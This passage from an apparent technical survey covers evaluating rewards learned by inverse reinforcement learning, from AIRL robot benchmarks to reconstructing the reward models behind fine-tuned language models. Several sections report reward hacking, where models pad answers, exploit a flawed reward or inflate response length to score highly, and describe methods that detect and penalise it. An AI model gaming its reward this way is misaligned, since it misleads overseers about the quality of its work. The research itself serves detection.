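The design also gives a more honest margin of error. Treating the nine scores as independent gives a standard error of 11.6 for the overall mean. But the experiment sampled only three rewards, and the standard error calculated from their three means is 23.0. With R rewards and K policies on each, the variance of the overall mean is

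σ_R²/R + σ_P²/(RK)

where σ_R² is the variance between rewards (about 1,584 here) and σ_P² the variance between policies trained on the same reward (about 13). Training a hundred policies on each of the three rewards would leave the standard error at 23, while nine rewards with one policy each would bring it down to 13. However, one policy per reward can't show whether a low score came from a bad reward or an unlucky retraining, so two or three are better. McKinney and colleagues' Half-Cheetah experiment, with ten rewards and five new policies on each, comes close to this design.

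Gleave and colleagues ran each version of AIRL with five seeds because its results varied so much, but they retrained policies only on the reward from the best run. The PointMaze experiment therefore provides only one row of the table for each version. For the state-only reward, both ends of the 95% interval in their appendix round to −27.3, but that interval contains no information about the other four runs.

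If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting the best run may overstate the reward's quality by less than this, because the selection presumably used the co-trained policy's return, which predicted the reward's quality poorly in that maze.

### What disagreement between seeds implies

The first two rewards in the invented example have almost the same retraining scores, so the experimenter still has to compare the rewards themselves on a shared set of transitions. This comparison can reveal errors even without the true reward. If two rewards have a correlation of ρ, at least one of them has a correlation with the true reward of no more than

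√((1 + ρ)/2)

For ρ = 0.80, this limit is 0.95. It is reached when the true reward is halfway between the two, because moving it closer to one moves it further from the other.

The same reasoning applies to the EPIC distance, which ignores shaping. Gleave and colleagues prove that it obeys the triangle inequality, so if two learned rewards are 0.4 apart, they can't both be less than 0.2 from the true reward. Agreement between seeds doesn't guarantee that the learned rewards are close to the true one, because all the seeds of one algorithm can make the same mistake.

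### Seed-to-seed agreement in a study of human choices

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) directly measured how closely rewards from different seeds agree. They learned a separate reward for each person from recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Each pedestrian contributed 85 to 146 crossings, had 30 seconds per crossing, and could move in four directions or wait.

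The study's method, SC-AIRL, is a version of AIRL for learning from people who plan only a few steps ahead. It trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 in the crossing task, and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. Another network sets each policy's weight in each state. SC-AIRL has no shaping term, so Kim and colleagues compared it with AIRL both with and without one.

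For each person, the study calculated the correlation between two learned rewards across all five actions in the states that person had visited. The table gives averages over people. A dash means that the study gives no figure.

| Rewards compared | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| SC-AIRL, different seeds | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| AIRL with shaping, different seeds | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| AIRL without shaping, different seeds | – | 0.85 |
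| SC-AIRL and AIRL without shaping | 0.78 | 0.83 and 0.88 |
| SC-AIRL and AIRL with shaping | 0.75 | 0.86 |

In the crossing task, SC-AIRL's reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the reward from AIRL without shaping, and 0.80 with the reward from SC-AIRL run on another seed. Taken at face value, these correlations suggest that changing the method altered the reward hardly more than changing the seed. If so, the two methods learn much the same reward, and someone who ran each method once could mistake seed noise for a difference between them.

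Comparing the two methods requires the seed-to-seed correlation for each, because noise in either one lowers the correlation between them. If two methods recover the same reward apart from independent noise, the correlation between them should be about the square root of the product of their seed-to-seed correlations. AIRL without shaping has no seed-to-seed correlation for the crossing task, so the similar values of 0.78 and 0.80 can't show whether the two methods recover the same reward.

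The calculation is possible for AIRL with shaping. In the crossing task, the expected correlation is √(0.80 × 0.85) = 0.82, and the observed correlation was 0.75. The observed correlation was lower than AIRL's own seed-to-seed correlation for all 52 people, so the method did make a difference in this task. On the highway, the expected correlation is 0.85 and the observed one was 0.86, so there is no sign of a difference beyond seed noise.

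The comparison between methods may also slightly overstate how similar their rewards are, because it paired runs with the same seed number. When Kim and colleagues replaced SC-AIRL's four planning depths with five and kept the seed, the old and new rewards had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.80 when they changed only the seed. The starting weights may therefore influence the final reward, and pairing different seeds across methods would keep that influence from inflating the similarity.

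This variation did not show up in the policies' scores. In one set of runs on all the crossing data with three seeds, SC-AIRL's most probable action matched the person's choice 76.8%, 76.8% and 76.7% of the time, but the rewards from two of those seeds had a correlation of only 0.80. Averages over people also hide the worst cases. For one driver, the rewards from two AIRL runs had a correlation of only 0.42.

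Coarser conclusions were more stable. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing states into ten groups by position and distance to the nearest car. With both methods and all three seeds, the recovered reward was higher for stepping forward than for waiting in every group, although people waited more often in six of the ten.

It is unclear how well rewards with these correlations would train new policies. In PointMaze, rewards that trained new policies well had correlations above 0.99 with the true reward, but those figures exclude shaping. The human study's correlations include it, so harmless shaping differences may have lowered them. On the other hand, the human study compares rewards only in states that people visited, and the rewards could differ more on a new policy's mistakes.

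The study trained no new policies on the frozen rewards. SC-AIRL's policies also received a reward from the task itself at the end of some episodes, for example after a collision, so the learned reward may not be enough on its own to teach the task. Kim and colleagues treat the learned reward as a description of each person within one environment, not as that person's true reward.

### When a reimplementation of AIRL fails

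Differences between implementations can be much larger than differences between seeds. Ni and colleagues rewrote AIRL for their f-IRL experiments, replacing its original optimiser, TRPO, with soft actor-critic. They tuned the learning rates and the number of stored samples for each robot. Even after what they call "tremendous tuning", the co-trained policies failed:

| Robot | Share of demonstrator's return |
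|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.01 |
| Walker2d | 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.19 |
| Ant | 0.00 |

These figures are averages over three seeds. Negative shares count as zero, so the true averages may be lower. The results were the same with 1, 4 and 16 demonstrations, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain them. Ni and colleagues note that two other groups had reported similar trouble with AIRL.

The original AIRL imitated its HalfCheetah demonstrator successfully, so the change of optimiser is an obvious possible explanation. A large study of adversarial imitation by Orsini and colleagues supports this. Adding AIRL's policy term, log π, to the discriminator significantly reduced performance, mainly because the term worked badly with soft actor-critic. They attribute this to the optimiser's reuse of old samples. Counting the entropy bonus twice could also contribute.

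Another possible explanation is that AIRL was trained too little. Ni and colleagues report training its policy and reward "once" per 1,000 environment steps. For f-MAX-RKL, another adversarial method, they ran 100 rounds of updates over the same number of steps. If "once" means a single gradient step, AIRL received far fewer updates.

Because imitation failed, these results can't show how good AIRL's rewards are when imitation succeeds. A reimplementation should first reproduce the original imitation scores, with the original optimiser if necessary. Changing the optimiser afterwards would show whether that choice affects the reward.

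### Regularisation and other settings

Orsini and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on settings, having varied up to 57 at once. They trained more than 120,000 agents with random combinations, removed the clearly bad options, and trained at least 250,000 more. But they scored the co-trained policies, not the rewards, and McKinney and colleagues' Half-Cheetah experiment showed that a setting can improve one while making the other worse.

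Orsini and colleagues judged each option by the 95th percentile of the scores it produced. This is roughly the score to expect from trying 13 random configurations and keeping the best. Nobody can pick the best one without the true reward, so typical results are likely to be lower.

Regularisation, which limits how closely the discriminator can fit its data, mattered mainly on harder tasks such as the Humanoid and a simulated hand. On the four easier robots, policies did very well without it. Spectral normalisation worked best overall, but dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty designed for adversarial training.

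The apparent value of regularisation depended on the discriminator's learning rate. Without regularisation, the best learning rate was one millionth, at least a hundred times lower than the best rate for the policy. Most regularised discriminators were much less sensitive to this setting. Comparing discriminators with and without regularisation at one ordinary learning rate would therefore overestimate the benefit of regularisation, so regularisation and the learning rate need to be varied together.

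There is less evidence about the rewards themselves. In Peng and colleagues' mirrored C-maze, a gradient penalty made AIRL's retraining scores better and much more consistent. In their S-maze, the scores were consistent only because AIRL always failed, with or without the penalty.

Gleave and colleagues found that the exact strength of regularisation was unimportant for the preference-based reward in PointMaze and mostly changed the scale of the output.

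The source of the demonstrations can also change which settings work best. Orsini and colleagues compared human and computer-generated demonstrations of opening a door and hammering a nail. AIRL's log-ratio reward worked best with the computer-generated demonstrations, while GAIL's original reward worked best with the human ones. More regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates also worked better with human demonstrations. Settings tuned on demonstrations from a trained policy may therefore not suit human ones, although this evidence comes from only two tasks.

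### Normalisation

Many implementations rescale each part of the state to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Orsini and colleagues found that this often affected performance more than the choice of reward formula or policy optimiser. Rescaling helped in some environments and hurt in others.

Normalising the inputs can also change a reward even when the network's weights are frozen. Suppose that, at the end of reward learning, a robot's speed averages 5 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1. The network then receives −5 as input when the robot stands still. If retraining recalculates the average from a beginner that moves at 1 metre per second, that input becomes −1, and the network rewards standing still as it used to reward moving at 4 metres per second. The experimenter should therefore save the input averages with the network and keep both fixed.

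The scale of the output also matters, because it sets the balance between the reward and the entropy bonus. Ni and colleagues found f-MAX-RKL extremely sensitive to its settings. It worked on three robots with its reward multiplied by 0.2, but HalfCheetah needed a multiplier of 2, a weaker gradient penalty, unnormalised states and a tenth of the stored samples. The entropy weight stayed the same, so the reward counted ten times as much relative to the entropy bonus on HalfCheetah.

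In a crossed design, rewards that differ only in scale could get different retraining scores. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation on one shared set of transitions prevents this.

### Stopping time and number of demonstrations

Rewards from two seeds may disagree only because of when training stopped. In the two-state world, a GAIL run gives A the higher reward if it stops while the learner visits A less often than the demonstrator does, and gives B the higher reward if it stops after the learner has started visiting A too often. The correlation between the two rewards is −1, although both runs imitate the same demonstrator and a few more updates might have reversed both rewards.

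Saving several checkpoints from each run helps to show whether the reward settled. If checkpoints from the last tenth of one run differ as much as the final rewards of two seeds, the reward never settled. If they agree within each run but differ between seeds, each run settled on a different reward. The PointMaze checkpoints can't distinguish these cases, because Gleave and colleagues took them from a single seed.

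Agreement between seeds can help decide when to stop training without the true reward. To choose how long to train the network that weights SC-AIRL's planning depths, Kim and colleagues took the training lengths that predicted people's choices well enough and picked the one whose measures of planning agreed best across three seeds. The same rule could work for reward checkpoints, but it also needs a test of quality, since rewards can agree because they are all too simple.

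More demonstrations should reduce errors from a small sample, but they can't remove shaping. In tests by Ni and colleagues, the effect on co-trained policies varied. On the Ant, the maximum-entropy method rose from 0.54 of the demonstrator's return with one demonstration to 0.71 with four and 0.81 with 16. On the HalfCheetah, f-MAX-RKL fell from 0.71 to 0.41, then rose to 0.65, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the data. Their retraining tests on the unchanged robots used only rewards learned from one demonstration. On the disabled Ant, f-IRL's reward did better with up to 50 demonstrations than with fewer, but the higher score came from the best seed, so it doesn't show how much the extra data helped.

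An experimenter can test whether more data would help by splitting the demonstrations in half and learning rewards from each half with several seeds. If rewards from different halves agree about as well as rewards from different seeds on the same half, more demonstrations probably won't improve agreement much. Kim and colleagues used the same demonstrations for every seed for each person, so their runs don't show how much the rewards vary with the choice of demonstrations.

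### Averaging rewards from several runs

If seeds differ only by independent noise, averaging their rewards brings the result closer to what the method would return on average over many seeds. When single rewards have a correlation of ρ, two separate averages of k rewards have a correlation of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.80, as for SC-AIRL in the crossing task, averaging three rewards should raise the correlation to 0.92, and averaging five should raise it to 0.95. The rewards must first be put on a common scale, or the one with the largest scale will dominate the average. Differences in shaping are not a problem, because the average of several shaping terms is also a shaping term.

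The same effect appears in the highway task, with a noisier measure. Kim and colleagues measured how much each driver's planning depth changed near another car. The results correlated at only about 0.2 between runs, and their correlation with impulsivity in single runs was between 0.18 and 0.23. Averaging the measure over three runs raised its correlation with impulsivity to 0.29, about the increase expected if the noise is independent across runs.

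Averaging can also remove isolated errors, as it did when McKinney and colleagues combined five reward networks in their grid. Suppose that on the six-square board, only one of five runs wrongly adds 0.1 for each step that ends in D. Averaging the five rewards shrinks the error to 0.02 per step, so staying in D earns only 0.2 and the best policy is to go to G, which earns 0.81. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five runs share.

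Averaging the rewards from several runs works badly when those rewards explain the behaviour in different ways. Suppose one run in the hall with two doors rewards the goal room and another returns log π_E. A policy trained on their average with the entropy bonus still goes left 90% of the time in the original hall, so retraining there reveals no problem. After the rooms are swapped, the two rewards favour opposite doors equally, and the policy picks a door at random. Comparing the two rewards on transitions from the swapped hall would have shown this conflict.

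## Recovering the reward behind a fine-tuned language model

Reward recovery is easier to check for language models than for people or ships, because the true reward can be known. Developers often fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning on a *reward model*, a network that scores each response to a prompt. An experimenter can do the same with a published reward model, which then serves as the true reward. The experimenter also has the original language model, so the algorithm can compare behaviour before and after fine-tuning.

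The dynamics are simple too. *From r to Q* (2024) treats the text so far as the state and the next *token*, a word or part of one, as the action, so the next state is the same text with the token added. Because this rule never changes, dynamics dependence cannot arise while a model only writes text. It could arise once the model uses tools or converses with people.

### The reward as a ratio of probabilities

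Call the starting model π₀, the fine-tuned model π_E, the prompt x and the response y. Fine-tuning usually maximises the reward R minus a penalty for leaving the starting model:

E_π[R(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Solving this for R and substituting the result into the objective gives

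β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest when π = π*. If fine-tuning reaches this optimum, π_E equals π*, and therefore

R(x,y) = β log(π_E(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward is a log-ratio of two known models plus a term that depends only on the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) used this relationship to train language models on human preferences without a separate reward model.

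Suppose π₀ answers a prompt politely 20% of the time and rudely 80% of the time, and fine-tuning changes both figures to 50%. With β = 1, the log-ratio of the new probability to the old is log 2.5 = 0.92 for the polite answer and log 0.625 = −0.47 for the rude one, so the polite answer's reward is 1.39 higher. The probabilities determine only this difference, so the rewards could be 1.39 and 0, or 101.39 and 100.

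The unknown prompt term does not affect training, because it adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt. It does affect comparisons of scores across prompts, such as those made to find where a model behaves worst. If β is also unknown, so is the overall scale of the rewards, but this does not change the ranking of responses to a prompt or the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards.

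The formula also doesn't determine which tokens earned the reward. *TreeBoN* (2024) notes that the log-ratio of a single token can serve as its reward or its advantage, and that reward shaping does not change this interpretation. Shaping terms cancel along a response, as they did along the route on the six-square board. If the potential of a finished response is zero, only the prompt's potential remains. The formula therefore determines the score of a whole response much better than the credit for each token.

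All of this assumes that fine-tuning reached the optimum. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) points out that theoretical work commonly assumes the model can represent the optimal policy, which often isn't true in practice. Training may also stop early. In either case, the log-ratio shows how fine-tuning changed the model, which may not reflect the reward accurately.

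A log-ratio reward can be computed even when nobody used a reward in training. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) applies the formula to models fine-tuned by supervised learning. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) applies it to two separately developed models, to find the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B. Being able to compute such a reward is therefore not evidence that a model was trained to pursue it.

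Rare tokens make the raw log-ratio hard to interpret. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its log-ratio is 6.9, while a rise from 1% to 50% gives only 3.9. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* multiplies each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which makes the first change negligible.

A separate reward network may also generalise better than the ratio. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward on the same preferences, using six language models. The log-ratio rewards depended more on exact wording and tended to be less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

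### IR³ and five known reward models

*IR³*, from February 2026, learns a separate network from samples alone. For each prompt, it mixes one response from the fine-tuned model with four from the starting model and trains the network to pick out the fine-tuned model's response. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given response came from the fine-tuned model is proportional to π_E/π₀, and hence to exp(R/β). The prompt term Z(x) is the same for all five responses, so it cancels and doesn't have to be computed.

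In the example above, a polite answer is four times as likely as a rude one to have come from the fine-tuned model, so the network learns to score the polite answer log 4 ≈ 1.39 higher. This score represents R/β, so anyone who retrains a model on it needs to multiply it by β or use a penalty weight of one.

The experiments started from Llama-2-7B and used five published reward models in turn as the true reward, with three random seeds each. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The two rewards gave the same response the higher score in 84% to 88% of pairs, and their top tenths of responses overlapped by 89% to 93%. Since the method cannot determine the prompt term, separate correlations for each prompt would be the fairest measure.

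*IR³* then trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards, starting from π₀. It compared them with policies trained to copy the fine-tuned model's responses and with policies trained using DPO, with those responses as the preferred ones and the starting model's as the rejected ones.

| Policy | Divergence from fine-tuned model | True reward | Wins against fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
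| Supervised copy | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on reconstructed reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

*IR³* reports that retraining recovered 96% to 99% of the gain from fine-tuning. The averages in its table give 94%, since retraining raised the true reward by 2.26, compared with 2.40 for fine-tuning. By either figure, retraining worked far better than it did with AIRL in PointMaze, where new policies failed in an unchanged maze.

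But this test is easier than retraining a robot from random weights. The new policy starts out fluent, and the reward network was trained on samples from the same starting model. The early mistakes that many robot rewards fail to handle are therefore either absent or well covered by the data. The starting model was also close to the target by one measure, and retraining removed only about half of the remaining divergence. A harder test would train a different language model on the reconstructed reward.

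DPO matched the fine-tuned model slightly better without learning a separate reward, so someone who only wants to copy the behaviour has little reason to reconstruct one. But people can examine a separate reward network. *IR³* splits the network's output into contributions from thousands of simpler features, then looks for features that are unusually active in known examples of *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score without doing the task well. For a model that had learned to pad its answers, it found 22 such features, including ones for restatement and needless caveats.

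Another way to check the reconstruction is to train the model further with a penalty on these features. In an experiment with a model that had exploited a flawed reward, the gap between the flawed reward and the true one fell from 1.86 to 0.41, and the true reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38. This suggests that the features had some causal connection to the exploitation. Finding them requires roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacking, so the method is less useful against a kind of hacking nobody has noticed.

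With 5,000 prompts instead of 50,000, the rank correlation fell only from 0.89 to 0.79, but the retrained policy's divergence from its target rose from 0.021 to 0.058, above the starting model's average of 0.046. *IR³* reports some of these divergences inconsistently, but if the figures are right, a reward with a correlation of 0.79 can move a policy away from the behaviour it is meant to reproduce.

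### Reconstructing a reward for less toxic text

An earlier experiment did the same for toxicity. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two small models, Pythia 70M and 410M, to write less toxic text. They then fitted a linear reward on top of a frozen language model, so that the fine-tuned model's non-toxic responses scored higher than the starting model's toxic ones.

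On 500 held-out sentences, the rewards classified toxicity with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The training pairs contrasted toxic with non-toxic text by design, so this accuracy shows only that the network can learn toxicity from suitable examples. It does not show that the algorithm could have identified toxicity as the goal from an unsorted sample of behaviour.

Joselowitz and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the recovered rewards. The table gives the probability of a toxic response over 15 seeds, with standard deviations where available.

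| Training | Pythia 70M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| On the true reward | 6.7% ± 0.4 | 22.2% ± 1.2 |
| On the recovered reward | 6.2% ± 1.0 | 22.3% ± 0.6 |

The smaller model provides the better evidence. Even training on the true reward reduced the larger model's toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, so there was little improvement to reproduce. When the original fine-tuning had gone badly, training on the recovered reward raised the smaller model's toxicity to 16.5%.

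Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the data, and several of these rewards classified the sentences about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers regard this variety as useful because a developer can choose a reward to suit the application. It is also a reason for caution when trying to establish what a model was trained on.

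*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) made that uncertainty explicit by estimating a probability distribution over linear rewards. The estimate uses pairs of responses, one from the fine-tuned model and one from its starting model. The method processes the pairs in five rounds, and the distribution narrows after each.

A model retrained on the first round's average reward avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off abruptly. Retraining on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as retraining on the true reward did, averaged over five runs. A second experiment, on helpfulness, tested the recovered reward on preferences rather than on a new policy. The reward scored the fine-tuned model's response higher in about 73% of pairs.

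The narrowing distribution is weaker evidence than the retraining. In exact Bayesian inference, five rounds give the same result as one pass through all the data, so any benefit must come from using more pairs or from the method's approximations. A distribution can also narrow around a wrong reward if the features omit something important.

Bou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.989 between the reward's uncertainty and a response's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the model's form, since the variance of a linear reward grows with the square of the features. The uncertainty may still help flag unfamiliar text, but the correlation doesn't independently confirm that the uncertainty is accurate.

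### Rewards learned from written demonstrations

Other methods start with examples of good responses and have no earlier reward model to recover. Without a true reward for comparison, their tests measure how useful the learned reward is, and many of these tests evaluate it only together with the policy that shaped it.

In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a critic learns to tell expert answers from a model's answers while the model learns to write like the expert. *rePIRL* (2026) also trains the reward and policy together, to avoid solving for the best policy after each reward update. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (October 2026) presents co-training as a response to the limits of fixed reward models. As with robots, a co-trained policy's good score is weak evidence about the final reward.

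Tests on fixed responses isolate the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* scores optimal and near-optimal solutions to held-out arithmetic problems that require up to five tool calls. Another common test, *best-of-N*, samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) tests R-AIRL, an adaptation of AIRL to step-by-step reasoning, by using the learned reward to choose among 16 sampled answers (best-of-N). Choosing by reward was more accurate than choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. Rewards trained with other models or on other tasks also improved accuracy in all 18 combinations tried, by 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points.

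The policies trained alongside R-AIRL's rewards beat supervised learning in seven of nine settings, counting the best of three reward versions in each. Their scores were again a poor guide to the quality of the reward. On school mathematics problems, one policy trained with a reward for every token solved 38.4%, compared with 70.1% for supervised learning, but using that same reward to choose among the policy's answers raised its score to 55.7%.

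R-AIRL also uses information beyond the demonstrations' style. It treats a model's reasoning as a good example if the final answer matches the expert's, and as a bad one if it doesn't. This makes the reward less likely to depend only on who wrote the text, but the method needs answers that are easy to compare.

Best-of-N is an easier test than retraining with reinforcement learning, because it only chooses among responses that a competent model already writes. Reinforcement learning keeps pushing for higher scores and can produce text unlike anything in the reward's training data. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) shows how much this difference can matter.

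PARED describes each response by eight features: another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the mix of topics, and length. A simple classifier learns to distinguish 4,000 demonstrations by GPT-5.1 from the policy's responses. When the resulting reward was used to pick the best of 16 responses from a different model, its pick beat a random choice in 58.2% of decided comparisons.

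Wiliński and colleagues then trained some policies on a reward that was fitted once and frozen, and others on a reward that was refitted as the policy changed. Some runs started from the original model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and others from a version already trained to copy the demonstrations. The table shows how often a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the trained model's response over the original model's, ignoring ties.

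| Reward features | Starting model | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without length | Original | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length | Supervised copy | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| With length | Original | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length | Supervised copy | 58.1% | 85.8% |

Training on the frozen reward with length made the supervised copy much worse, since it had won 79.0% of comparisons before any reinforcement learning. That reward gave higher scores to longer responses, and the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the policy's responses scored higher than the demonstrations about 92% of the time under this reward, so the fault lay in the reward and not in the optimiser.

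Removing length from the features almost eliminated the advantage of refitting. The frozen reward then also outperformed training directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which reached 72.4% from the original model. The reward therefore contained useful information from the demonstrations beyond those two scores, and a new policy could learn it without further reward updates.

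The frozen rewards in this experiment were fitted before policy training. A further experiment could freeze the refitted reward at the end of a run and train another copy of the starting model on it. This would show whether refitting had removed the preference for length or only kept correcting it as the policy changed.
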